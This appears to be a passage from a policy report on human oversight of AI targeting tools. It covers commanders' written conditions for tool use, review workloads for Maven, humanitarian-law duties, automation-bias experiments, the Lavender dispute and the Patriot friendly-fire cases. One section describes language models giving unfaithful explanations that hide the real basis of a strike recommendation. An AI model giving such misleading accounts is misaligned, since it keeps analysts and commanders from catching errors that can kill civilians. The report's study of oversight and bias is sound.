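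A tired operator has fewer limits to remember if the system itself enforces some of the commander's conditions. FAS's *Battle Group Operations*, a set of Navy training slides, teaches trainees that they cannot fire any weapon from the three lowest "weapon postures" until an operator raises the posture. The designers of a decision tool could likewise make it block flags from outside the approved area or stop passing on targets once the approval expires.

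The analogy between Phalanx and AI decision tools has limits. CNA, a research organisation that advises the Navy, notes in *Incorporating Autonomy into Warfighting* that the risk of collateral damage is relatively low when a ship at sea defends itself against missiles. A targeting tool may scan a town, where that risk is higher. Phalanx also has one job, while a platform like Maven has dozens, so a commander would learn very little about how people were using Maven from a single switch between manual and automatic. Officers can see which mode a gun is in more easily than they can see that their analysts have begun to accept every recommendation.

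### When a detector meets new surroundings

The approval should state where the tool may be used, as an invented example shows. Suppose a detector finds 90% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of other objects. Near the front line, 20% of the objects it examines are military vehicles. The commander then extends its use to a rear district where only 2% are. The table gives the average results for 1,000 objects and two possible remedies for the rear district.

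| Where and how the unit uses the detector | Military objects | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front line, normal setting | 200 | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| Rear district, normal setting | 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Rear district, strict setting that finds 70% and wrongly flags 1% | 20 | 14 | 9.8 | 59% |
| Rear district, second independent detector must agree | 20 | 16.2 | 2.5 | 87% |

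The detector works as well in the rear district as at the front, but real targets are rarer in the rear. Analysts who learned at the front that about four in five flags are right would trust the flags just as much in the rear, where nearly three in four are wrong.

Both remedies miss more of the 20 military vehicles. The strict setting misses six instead of two, and requiring confirmation from a second detector raises the number to about four. That requirement works only if the two detectors make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely if they read the same video or share training data. The commander therefore needs to know where the confirming report came from.

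In this example, only the mix of objects changed. New terrain or weather can also make the detector less accurate. If snow cut its detection rate from 90% to 45% without changing the number of false alarms, the detector would miss 110 of the 200 military vehicles at the front, and the share of its flags that were correct would fall from 82% to 69%.

Something similar happened to Maven, at least as of 2024. Citing Bloomberg, the Kyiv Independent reported that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%. Maven's figure fell to 30% in snow. Its training images at the time came largely from deserts. These figures are weak evidence of Maven's accuracy today. They also don't separate missed tanks from false alarms, and a fair comparison would need the soldiers' accuracy in snow. Still, a commander who had relied on the 60% average in snow would have expected twice as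 many correct identifications as the software made.

Testing before each move would catch some of these problems. *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, a set of practices for testing military AI, recommends new tests before every redeployment to a different operational environment. It also recommends a process for finding and fixing hazards when the environment changes significantly, with defined roles for tactical units. Redeployment tests can be lighter than those for the first fielding. For a detector, an afternoon of testing on a few hundred labelled images from the new district could reveal a large drop in accuracy, but it couldn't establish that the error rate is very low.

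### How many targets people can review

During the campaign against Iran, Maven generated about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with a staff of roughly 20, according to an opinion article in the Fort Worth Star-Telegram. That is an average of one target every 86 seconds. If each target needed 20 minutes of review, reviewing them all would take about 333 hours. To finish in a day, the unit would need 14 reviewers working at all times, which would take 28 people on twelve-hour shifts with no breaks.

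Twenty people on twelve-hour shifts have 240 working hours a day. If they only reviewed targets, they could spend at most about 14 minutes on each, but they would also have to run the platform, match weapons to targets and assess the damage.

The calculation doesn't show that anyone rushed a particular strike. The 20 minutes is an assumption; an isolated radar site may take less and an apartment building far more. Staff may have examined some of the targets before the war. The figure of 20 people matches Georgetown's finding about exercises in which a small cell used Maven, so it may not be a count of the people who worked on the Iran strikes. To know how much review took place, outsiders would need to know how many reviewers there were, how long they spent on each target and how many targets they rejected.

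A commander can set a limit in advance on how many targets a team reviews in an hour. The limit is the number of reviewers multiplied by 60 and divided by the minutes each review takes. If the software produces more targets than that, the commander has to let the surplus wait or find more reviewers. Otherwise reviewers will spend less time on each target, even though nobody decided that they should.

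Maven's output has grown much faster than staffs are likely to. Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that it could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. If each review took 20 minutes, 5,000 targets would need 1,667 reviewer-hours, or about 70 people working at any given time. An Army experiment described in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* raised the prospect of small teams examining 1,000 targets an hour, which would take 333 simultaneous reviewers at the same pace. Manson thinks that the ability to verify and cross-check is quietly eroding. CSIS is more optimistic, concluding that because people can validate the AI's labels within Maven, the platform can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". That could be true of a cell with a short queue, but it's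 hard to see how it could remain true however long the queue gets, since validating labels takes time.

Witnesses raised this concern at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026. They said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The hearing notice from the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that examines human rights but does not write laws, lists five witnesses, including representatives of Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (*Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, 2026). The witnesses' warning was an argument about control and did not measure how often approvers miss errors. The review arithmetic still makes it plausible, because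 an approver with 86 seconds can do little except decide whether to trust the system.

In SpaceWar's report on the war, the vice chair of the Stop Killer Robots campaign similarly asked to what degree people review each listed target and verify its legality before they authorise a strike. According to *Testing the Limits* (2026), published on the international law blog Opinio Juris, model tests reveal little about how systems behave in hierarchical organisations under time pressure. A commander could learn more from a timed exercise with the unit's own staff. The staff would review a queue that includes known false targets at the expected pace, and the commander would count how many get through.

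### What the law asks of the person who decides

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, gives the people who plan and decide on attacks three main duties. In the observations that open its *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, the International Committee of the Red Cross insists that people must make the legal judgements themselves. They can use software to inform a judgement, but they and their commanders remain responsible for it.

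The duty of distinction limits attacks to combatants, civilians directly taking part in hostilities, and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A detector can flag a truck that resembles the launchers in its training images, but it can't determine whether the truck is a launcher, whether the army has abandoned it or whether a farmer is now using the chassis. Buildings are even harder to classify. A school can become a military objective when troops fight from it and lose that status when they leave, so a record that was correct last year may no longer provide a legal basis for an attack.

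Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Software can estimate how far fragments will fly and how many people are usually in a building. But no formula determines how many civilian deaths would be excessive in an attack on a launcher, and the answer changes with the launcher's importance to the battle. A green light for "low collateral damage" can inform the commander's decision but cannot replace it.

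The third duty is to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. Attackers must do what they feasibly can to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce the harm, and call off the strike if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. This duty bears most directly on the conditions in an employment approval. If a commander knows that only 27% of a detector's flags in a district are right, and another drone is available for a second look, a strike that relied on the flag alone would be very hard to defend.

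The ICRC takes a similar view but gives no figures. It says commanders must assess information from all available sources, so relying solely on any one output for a legal assessment is "unlikely to satisfy this obligation". It advises militaries to design and use decision tools so that people can check an output against another source, understand the tool's limits and assumptions in the circumstances, and disregard it when they should. It also asks for enough time to deliberate, and notes that militaries have recognised "tactical patience" (deliberately slowing the pace) as a way to reduce civilian casualties.

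Arthur Holland Michel, who wrote the report that the ICRC's observations introduce, also points out that when a platform merges many steps into a single proposal, the last person can only accept or reject the whole. When separate people identified the object, chose the weapon and estimated the damage, each could object. A commander can restore some of those decisions by requiring analysts to record a judgement at each step, before the software shows them its recommended strike.

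Faster analysis can also help with legal compliance. The ICRC acknowledges that the duty to use available information is easier to meet with a tool that finds more of it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes software that offers a targeting officer additional data to confirm or reject. The data can then be used in checks for collateral damage. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns for fewer civilian casualties, told the magazine that AI could help militaries improve their record. A commander might reasonably approve a tool that finds reasons not to strike well before approving one that proposes strikes, because a mistaken proposal to strike can kill people, while a mistaken warning usually just causes delay.

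The ICRC's advice leaves the difficult quantities unspecified. "Sufficient time" might mean two minutes or two hours, so the commander has to define it in terms a duty officer can apply.

### A sample approval

The following approval is invented. It covers the launcher detector in an imaginary operation and would fit on one page.

| Item | Condition |
|---|---|
| Tool | Launcher detector, version 4.2. This approval lapses if anyone changes the model |
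| Approved task | Flag possible truck-mounted launchers in drone video for analysts to examine |
| Not approved | Identifying people, estimating civilian harm or sending fire orders |
| Place | Northern district, except the town and a 2 km belt around it |
| Time | 3 to 6 March, 06:00 to 18:00 |
| Conditions | Dry, open ground without snow or smoke; drone at 2,000 to 4,000 metres |
| Setting | Strict threshold. The intelligence chief may lower it only to warn troops of an attack |
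| People | Two qualified analysts per shift, with a legal adviser on call |
| Confirmation | One current source that uses neither the same video nor the same model |
| Review limit | Six flags an hour, at 20 minutes each. Further flags wait |
| Suspend use if | Snow or smoke arrives; the second source fails; the enemy starts using decoys; analysts reject eight of any 20 consecutive flags; or more than 12 flags are waiting |
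| Who may suspend | Any analyst on duty. Only the commander may resume use |
| Fallback | Analysts search the video without the detector |
| Authorised by | Commander's name, signature, date and time |

Any one analyst can stop the detector, but only the commander can restart it, because a mistaken pause usually does less harm than a mistaken strike. The number of waiting flags is limited because 12 of them take two hours to work through, and by then a launcher may have driven away and the first video may be worthless. The threshold of eight rejections is a crude alarm, and proper statistical monitoring would set it from test data.

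A bill introduced in July 2026, the *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), would make parts of such a page compulsory for the US military. Its sponsors are Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Tom Barrett, a Republican, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The Pentagon would have to identify each commander or operator responsible for authorising, supervising and ending any use of force that involves an autonomous weapon or an "artificial intelligence-enabled system". For five years, someone would also have to verify each target with a secondary source or data "not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence".

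The second rule is weaker than the confirmation line in the sample. It does not require the second source to be independent of the first, so an analyst's report based on the same faulty video would seem to satisfy it, because a person had contributed something. The bill also does not define "artificial intelligence-enabled system", so lawyers could argue over whether the term covers a tool that only ranks targets. The bill does require the Pentagon to report how far the rules prevented or delayed the use of force, which would give both sides of the argument some evidence.

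### Are such conditions too slow or too vague for combat?

An officer might object that checking a page of conditions would delay the staff while the enemy acts. Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, told KTVZ that AI is "exponentially increasing" the speed at which commanders must complete the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The side that completes the cycle faster has an advantage.

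The attack on USS *Stark*, which killed 37 sailors, is a caution for anyone who favours conditions on use. The Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* reported that Brindel, the ship's captain, said he had no time to switch Phalanx from manual to automatic. In the U.S. Naval Institute's account, the officer in charge noticed at 21:07 that the Iraqi jet had changed course. The crew put the gun in standby at 21:08, and a lookout reported an incoming missile at 21:09. The crew had not prepared for the decision, and two minutes was not enough time to make it.

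But the caution about automatic mode was probably not the main cause. Investigators suspected that the gun was not fully working. The Navy's board of inquiry found that Brindel had let the ship's air defence readiness "disintegrate" until the team in the combat information centre could not defend the ship, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*. Brindel disputed this and blamed the radars and electronics. If the board was right, a prepared crew with a clear trigger for changing modes, such as a warplane turning towards the ship, might have had a chance. This is a reason to write down when a unit may move to a faster procedure as well as when it must stop.

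Decision tools seldom have to work within seconds. A commander writes the approval before the operation, so it doesn't delay a strike. Confirmation and review do take time, and 20 minutes may be too long if a launcher is raising its missile. The commander can approve a shorter procedure for that case in advance, perhaps limited to open country with no civilians nearby. Missile defence, which the House bill exempts, needs an even faster procedure.

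A large war against a well-armed opponent would test the review limit more severely. If the software produced thousands of valid targets a day, the limit would leave some of them standing, and those forces could kill the commander's own troops. Probasco and colleagues say that the speed and number of decisions should match the risks of the context, which suggests sorting the queue by risk. Tanks moving in column through empty desert need less review than a house in a town. Spending 20 minutes on the tanks would waste reviewers' time, but reviewing the house for only 86 seconds would be reckless towards the people in it.

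A condition is clear enough if two duty officers with the same information would agree on whether it applies. "Do not use in poor weather" invites argument, but a tired analyst can apply "stop when snow is visible in the video" at once. Some conditions will remain unclear however carefully a staff drafts them, because enemy decoys are meant to go unnoticed and nobody can say exactly when a population's habits have changed. An end date helps in these cases because it forces a review even if no one has seen a reason for one.

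The case for written conditions rests mostly on reasoning and practice with older weapons. Probasco and colleagues report no trial in which units with such conditions made fewer mistakes than units without them. A fairly inexpensive exercise could test this by giving two similar staffs the same tool and moving both to unfamiliar terrain partway through. Until someone runs one, the case is strong enough to justify writing a page of conditions, but not to assume that commanders will follow them under pressure. A commander can loosen any of them, as the Israeli military reportedly loosened its own rules after October 2023. If the next higher headquarters had to agree to any relaxation, a second officer would at least have to consider it, and investigators would know afterwards who had agreed.

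## How far people rely on machine advice

A commander's conditions can give reviewers time and a second source to check outputs against, but these help only if the reviewers then reject wrong outputs. Researchers have tested whether people do so in experiments where some of the advice is deliberately wrong. Participants can err by following wrong advice (automation bias) or by rejecting good advice (under-reliance or algorithm aversion).

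### Experiments with the public

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, each person had ten test rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which was right or wrong at random. They could then change their answer, and did so in 23% of these rounds.

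That figure includes good changes as well as bad ones, so it measures influence rather than automation bias. The task was also too hard for most people. Even in practice, with no time limit, they got only 53% right on a question with two possible answers, so they were close to guessing and had good reason to take advice.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much more deference. They ran a simulated drone mission with 135 people at a university and 423 online. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol they thought it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot said it could make mistakes, and it agreed or disagreed at random.

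When the machine's advice contradicted their identifications, the university group reversed 58.3% of them and the online group reversed 67.3%. In those cases, accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the university group and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the online group. A humanoid robot was only slightly more persuasive than a plain machine that displayed text.

Participants could not go back to the evidence, however. In the university group, those who gave way to the machine had been 49% confident in their first answer on average, compared with 66% for those who kept theirs. An analyst who can replay the drone video is in a better position, and Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble real military procedure. The task is closer to the situation of an approver who sees a label on a screen and cannot view the footage.

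In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, a study with Britain's defence science laboratory, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) showed 295 people online 80 faces, half of them real and half synthetic. Each face came with guidance, which was wrong for 40 of the 80. On average, participants agreed with the guidance on 30.3 of the 40 faces where it was correct and 17.3 of the 40 where it was wrong. Pearson and colleagues interpret this gap as a sign that people used the guidance strategically.

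Participants followed correct guidance more often than wrong guidance, probably mostly because they could tell some of the faces apart themselves. In earlier research, people without guidance got about 67% right. At that rate, participants would have agreed with the correct guidance on about 27 of 40 faces and with the wrong guidance on about 13 of 40 without seeing it. The guidance therefore changed three or four answers in each group of 40, and wrong guidance swayed people about as much as correct guidance. Overall accuracy was 66%, no better than without guidance. Participants relied on guidance labelled as human about as much as on guidance labelled as AI.

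### Cadets and serving personnel

These results may not carry over to soldiers, who have more training and more reason to take the task seriously. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the answer, cadets switched to the AI's advice 8.3% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 18.2% for the comparison group, after statistical adjustment.

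The cadets also considered how well tested their adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when they read that it had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they read that testing was still under way. Members of the public in the comparison group barely distinguished between the two descriptions.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that military training made the difference. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets took it in 2025, after chatbots had made AI errors familiar to many people. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% right in practice compared with the public's 52%, although the gap in automation bias remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for this. The cadets were also students who had not yet worked on a military staff.

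Cadets can be easy to sway when a question has no correct answer. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American military cadets worked with a robot or a human adviser for three months. They then faced a dilemma that set soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. After advice to minimise total deaths, 30 of them changed their answer, and the robot was as influential as the human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 changed again. Some might have changed their minds anyway, since the study had no group that answered repeatedly without advice. The result still matters for targeting, because judgements about proportionality have no correct answer either.

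The evidence closest to real military work comes from Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*. They tested 36 active-duty personnel formally trained to search sonar images of the seabed for threats. A tool circled possible targets, and the operators accepted or rejected each cue. While rested, the operators accepted 26.8% of the false cues and rejected 21.7% of the valid ones. They found 79.4% of the main targets with the tool and 78.7% without it, so the tool had no measurable benefit.

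### Rejecting good advice

A reviewer who rejected every output would catch all the errors but make the tool useless. Under-reliance can also kill people. In 1988, the crew of USS *Vincennes* shot down an airliner after rejecting what Kahn and colleagues describe as a correct identification by the ship's Aegis system.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode correct AI advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so their overrides created more than twice as many errors as they fixed. If they had followed the AI every time, they would have made about 11 more correct decisions in every 100.

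Kahn and colleagues report higher figures, with cadets rejecting correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%. These figures are probably too high. The cadets' percentage is based on 516 rounds, almost the same as the number of easy rounds in which they received AI advice (236 cadets, five rounds each, AI advice in 44%). The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's correct initial answer, and cadets who kept that answer did not reject the advice.

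Operators may stop using a good tool after seeing it make an obvious mistake. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on an automated aid after it made errors on easy targets, even though it was perfect on difficult ones. An analyst who sees a detector label a bus as a launcher may likewise ignore its labels for small, distant vehicles, where it could be most useful. Frequent false alarms can have the same effect.

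### Experience, time pressure and confidence

Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice. The predicted chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those in the middle of the range and 16% for those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they understand. The later comparison of cadets with the public does not support this pattern, because background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice.

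Skill at the task also affects reliance. In the nine-country study, people who got every practice round wrong switched their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, while those with perfect practice scores did so 18% of the time. The stated amount of testing had little effect on people who already distrusted AI, but those with above-average trust switched more often when they read that the algorithm was well tested. Officially describing a tool as tested can therefore increase reliance among the people who already trust it most, whether or not the tests covered the present conditions.

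The effect of time pressure is harder to assess. Horowitz and Kahn's participants switched slightly more often in the harder rounds, by about 3.5 percentage points when the advice came from an AI. But those rounds varied both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was hidden, so either could explain the increase. Smith and colleagues allowed up to three hours per session. Neither experiment shows how many errors an approver would miss with 86 seconds per target, the average pace reported for the first day of the Iran campaign.

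Smith and colleagues tested the effects of fatigue by keeping operators awake for about 24 hours. The operators still found 78.3% of the main targets with the tool's help, but their confidence became a worse guide to whether they were right. Its accuracy as a guide fell from 0.75 to 0.70, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. No tired operators did the task without the tool, so the experiment can't show whether the tool protected them from mistakes. It does suggest that commanders should give less weight to a tired operator who says they are certain.

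*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that transparency improved how accurately people used automated advice, but showing the machine's own confidence did not. A confidence percentage could help an operator concentrate on the doubtful cases, but it doesn't show what to check.

### Why a fluent explanation can mislead

Language models can explain their recommendations, which ought to help a reviewer find mistakes, but people tend to take a coherent explanation as a sign that the answer is right. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* warns that students may accept advice because it appears coherent, without evaluating it.

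The danger is greater if the explanation is unfaithful, meaning that it does not describe what produced the output. Suppose a model recommends a strike on a truck because an outdated record lists a launcher at that location, but the explanation it gives is that the truck's length and number of axles match a launcher's. The analyst measures the truck, finds that the length is right and approves the target. The explanation led the analyst to check the truck's length instead of the outdated record. Without any explanation, the analyst might have asked where the identification came from.

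In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants judged whether a model's answers were correct. They accepted more answers when they saw the model's reasoning steps or an explanation written afterwards. "False trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was lowest when the explanation gave points both for and against the answer. Similarly, an exploratory analysis in *Confirmation bias* (2025) found that when the model's guess was wrong, people who had seen arguments for both possible answers were more accurate than people who had not.

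More capable models appear to give fewer misleading explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of its own answer helped other models predict what it would do in related cases. The explanations helped on average, but about 7% of those from the most capable models and about 15% of those from small ones led every predictor to the wrong answer. The predictors were models, so human analysts might be misled more or less often.

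Explanations can improve results without improving people's judgement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people acted correctly on the advice 61.8% of the time when they saw only an overall recommendation, and 66.9% of the time when they also saw explanations and separate advice for each type of data. They did better because they followed the AI more often, but they were no better at telling good advice from bad. If a change of terrain made a tool wrong most of the time, the same display could make results worse.

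Professionals can also rely too heavily on machine advice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias when they used an advanced language model for diagnosis. Comparable experiments with serving officers or intelligence analysts are hard to find.

### The dispute over Lavender

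The best-known allegation of a superficial human check concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that scores people as suspected militants. In April 2024, Israeli intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that early in the war in Gaza they had spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They said the army had already checked a sample of Lavender's output and found about 90% of it accurate. Confirming that a target was male could not show whether he had any connection to an armed group.

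The Israeli military rejected this account in a statement that the Guardian published the same month. It denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said its rules require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the relevant legal definitions.

Kahn and colleagues also doubt the first reports, and cite a December 2024 Washington Post investigation in calling the claim that operators had only seconds to decide "likely incorrect". They think the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

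The public evidence doesn't settle how far analysts relied on the machine's advice. A rule requiring verification doesn't show how long analysts spent on it, and a few anonymous sources may not have known what other units did. Records of how long analysts spent on each name and how many names they rejected would be much more informative. The cause of any heavy reliance also matters, because if commanders chose a low threshold and told analysts to accept the results, the analysts were following policy, and teaching them about automation bias would not have solved the problem.

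### Measuring the person and the tool together

To find out whether a human check works, testers need to compare three results on the same cases: the person alone, the tool alone and the two together. Many evaluations don't test the tool alone, perhaps because people assume that adding a person makes the tool safer. *Confirmation bias* found no evidence that people working with a language model were more accurate than the model by itself. Pearson and colleagues cite a face-matching study in which people using simulated recognition software did worse than the software alone. The participants overturned correct matches and failed to overturn wrong ones.

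Smith and colleagues could not publish their tool's accuracy for security reasons, so nobody outside the project can make this comparison for the sonar operators. The table uses their published rates to show how much the comparison depends on the tool's accuracy. It assumes that operators accept 26.8% of false cues and reject 21.7% of valid ones, however accurate the tool is.

| Valid cues in every 100 | Errors if the operator accepts every cue | False cues accepted after a check | Valid cues rejected | Total errors after a check |
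|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 10.7 | 13.0 | 23.7 |
| 80 | 20 | 5.4 | 17.4 | 22.7 |
| 90 | 10 | 2.7 | 19.5 | 22.2 |
| 98 | 2 | 0.5 | 21.3 | 21.8 |

At these rates, the check reduces the total number of errors only if fewer than about 77 cues in 100 are valid. But the total isn't enough to judge the check, because the two kinds of error have different consequences. If 90 cues in 100 are valid, the check stops about seven false ones and loses about 20 valid ones. That may be better than having no check if each false cue could lead to a strike on a civilian truck, and worse if each lost cue is a mine in a ship's path. The commander has to decide how many missed targets are acceptable to prevent one wrongful attack.

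Operators' error rates would probably change as the tool improved. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate tool than with one whose accuracy varies. In several of the experiments above, the advice was wrong about half the time. An analyst whose tool is wrong once in 50 cases has much less reason to stay alert, so a test with many planted errors could make the human check look better than it is. Testers should plant errors at a realistic rate, which requires many more cases.

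Tests of how far operators rely on machine advice should record the operator's answer before showing the advice. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses two measures that depend on this step. One is how often people keep a correct answer when the AI contradicts it with a wrong one, and the other is how often the final answer is right when the person and the AI disagree at first. Both measures cover only initial disagreements, so they don't count ordinary agreement as reliance. Answering first may also help operators check the advice. Holbrook and colleagues suggest a period of deliberation before the advice appears, because interventions that make people think analytically reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals.

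On present evidence, trained operators who can see the underlying data and have plenty of time might reject about three in four false cues, while also rejecting some valid ones. That estimate comes from 36 people and one kind of sonar task. It would be unwise to assume the same rate for a hurried approver who sees only a label and a ranked list. Even a careful operator will probably approve the target if the mistake is in a record they never open.

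## Training and qualifying operators

An operator who never opens the record behind a recommendation may not know that such records go out of date, or may never have practised checking them. A course can teach this fact and provide the practice. Probasco and colleagues propose that operators study a decision tool and experiment with it in safe conditions before any examination, and that the unit's commander decide whether to formally qualify them.

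They do not set out a syllabus, but the US Army already has a similar process for qualifying crews on Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017) describes this process, much of which would suit the launcher detector from the earlier examples.

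### From the classroom to the commander's signature

The course would start with the tool's limits. Operators would learn which vehicles and landscapes appear in the detector's training images, how snow affects it, and why most of its flags can be right at the front but wrong in a rear district. They would also learn where each item on the screen comes from. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist working with Patriot and similar systems. He argues that operators often need to know an automated system deeply to intervene at the right moment, so automation can increase the training they need.

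Operators can practise fairly cheaply. Graves and colleagues built a desktop trainer for Patriot crews from unclassified material, with still images in place of a live radar picture. In the first module, the trainee makes three decisions, marks the information that mattered most and hears how experts reasoned. Later modules give less help, and in the last three, trainees whose choices differ sharply from the experts' see the scenario move towards catastrophe before they can reconsider. A trainer for the launcher detector could use old drone video and have no connection to any weapon.

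The next step is exercises with planted errors and degraded data. Before a Patriot unit deploys, an outside team puts its crews through three or four simulated air battles a day, each lasting 20 to 45 minutes, and reviews each one with them. Simulation staff can add surprises at short notice, and some scenarios include failing equipment or communications. For the launcher detector, evaluators could plant an outdated record, supply two reports from the same sensor, or cut off the second source to see whether the analysts notice.

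Patriot's warrant officers, who are its technical specialists, must score at least 80% on every exam in their basic course. Examiners could set the same pass mark for a test of catching wrong outputs, but its usefulness would depend on how many errors they planted in the test. The table shows the chance of passing for three hypothetical operators. The middle one resembles the sonar operators in the experiment described earlier, who rejected about 73% of false cues.

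| Share of wrong outputs the operator normally catches | Chance of passing with 10 planted errors | Chance of passing with 50 planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93% | 99% |
| 73% | 47% | 17% |
| 60% | 17% | 0.2% |

If an exam contained ten planted errors, about one in six of the weakest operators would pass by luck. With fifty, almost none would, but if one output in ten is wrong, the exam would need 500 cases, or 167 hours at 20 minutes each. Examiners could use shorter cases or add up results from several exercises. They would also need to score separately how often operators accept correct outputs.

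The commander gives the final signature on an operator's certification and has a reason to be lenient. A Patriot fire unit needs at least two certified crews to count as ready, so failing candidates can leave it short of crews. Hawley criticises the Army's training before 2003 for focusing on certifying crews for the duty rota and doing too little to build their skill. Outside examiners would reduce the temptation to pass weak candidates. The certification should also name the tool and the role, since an analyst who is good at checking flags may not be competent to approve strikes.

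A qualification should expire on a set date, or sooner if developers change the model or the unit moves to unfamiliar surroundings. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how Tesla drivers, by contrast, receive new driver-assistance software over the air with written notes and no test. The right interval depends on how quickly the skill fades, which a service could measure by retesting a sample of operators every few months.

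### Patriot and Aegis

Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with Aegis, the air-defence system on US Navy ships, to show how an organisation can encourage or restrain automation bias. The two systems do similar jobs. Like Phalanx, each can either leave the firing to a person or fire unless someone stops it.

The Army relied more on automation than the Navy did. Official Army guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement the default, and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War encouraged crews to trust the system. On the Navy's Aegis ships, several qualified sailors take part in identifying a radar contact, and they can do this by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode.

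During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. These were two of 11 Patriot engagements by US units in the war. The software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence.

Commanders then had units keep their launchers on standby so that people could take a second look before firing. In Hawley's account, this precaution failed when radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. There was no missile at the predicted location, and the interceptor homed in on the F/A-18.

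Investigators and researchers found several causes of the Patriot missile system's friendly fire problems, including training. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers who controlled Patriot's fire had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied". The Army's board of inquiry criticised "rote drills".

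The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, put more weight on doctrine and design. In passages quoted by MIT Technology Review, it criticized Patriot's "operating philosophy, protocols, displays, and software" and poor links that could leave a battery "very much alone". It wanted operators to have more control, which would require changes to software and displays as well as training.

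Hawley faults the design of Patriot's automatic mode, the Army's reliance on it, and the preparation of its crews. Engineers had adapted the mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower and more crowded airspace, where misidentification is more likely, and its automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. After 1991, the Army came to rely on this mode while reducing its crews' training and experience.

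The crews in the shootdowns "did what they had been trained to do", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. The shootdowns are therefore better evidence that training can create automation bias than that it can remove it, and more training of the same kind could have made the problem worse.

The comparison with Aegis does not isolate the effect of training, because the two services also differed in doctrine, staffing and the machines themselves. Aegis crews can switch on automatic identification functions one at a time, whereas Hawley calls Patriot's automatic mode "mostly an all-or-none" affair.

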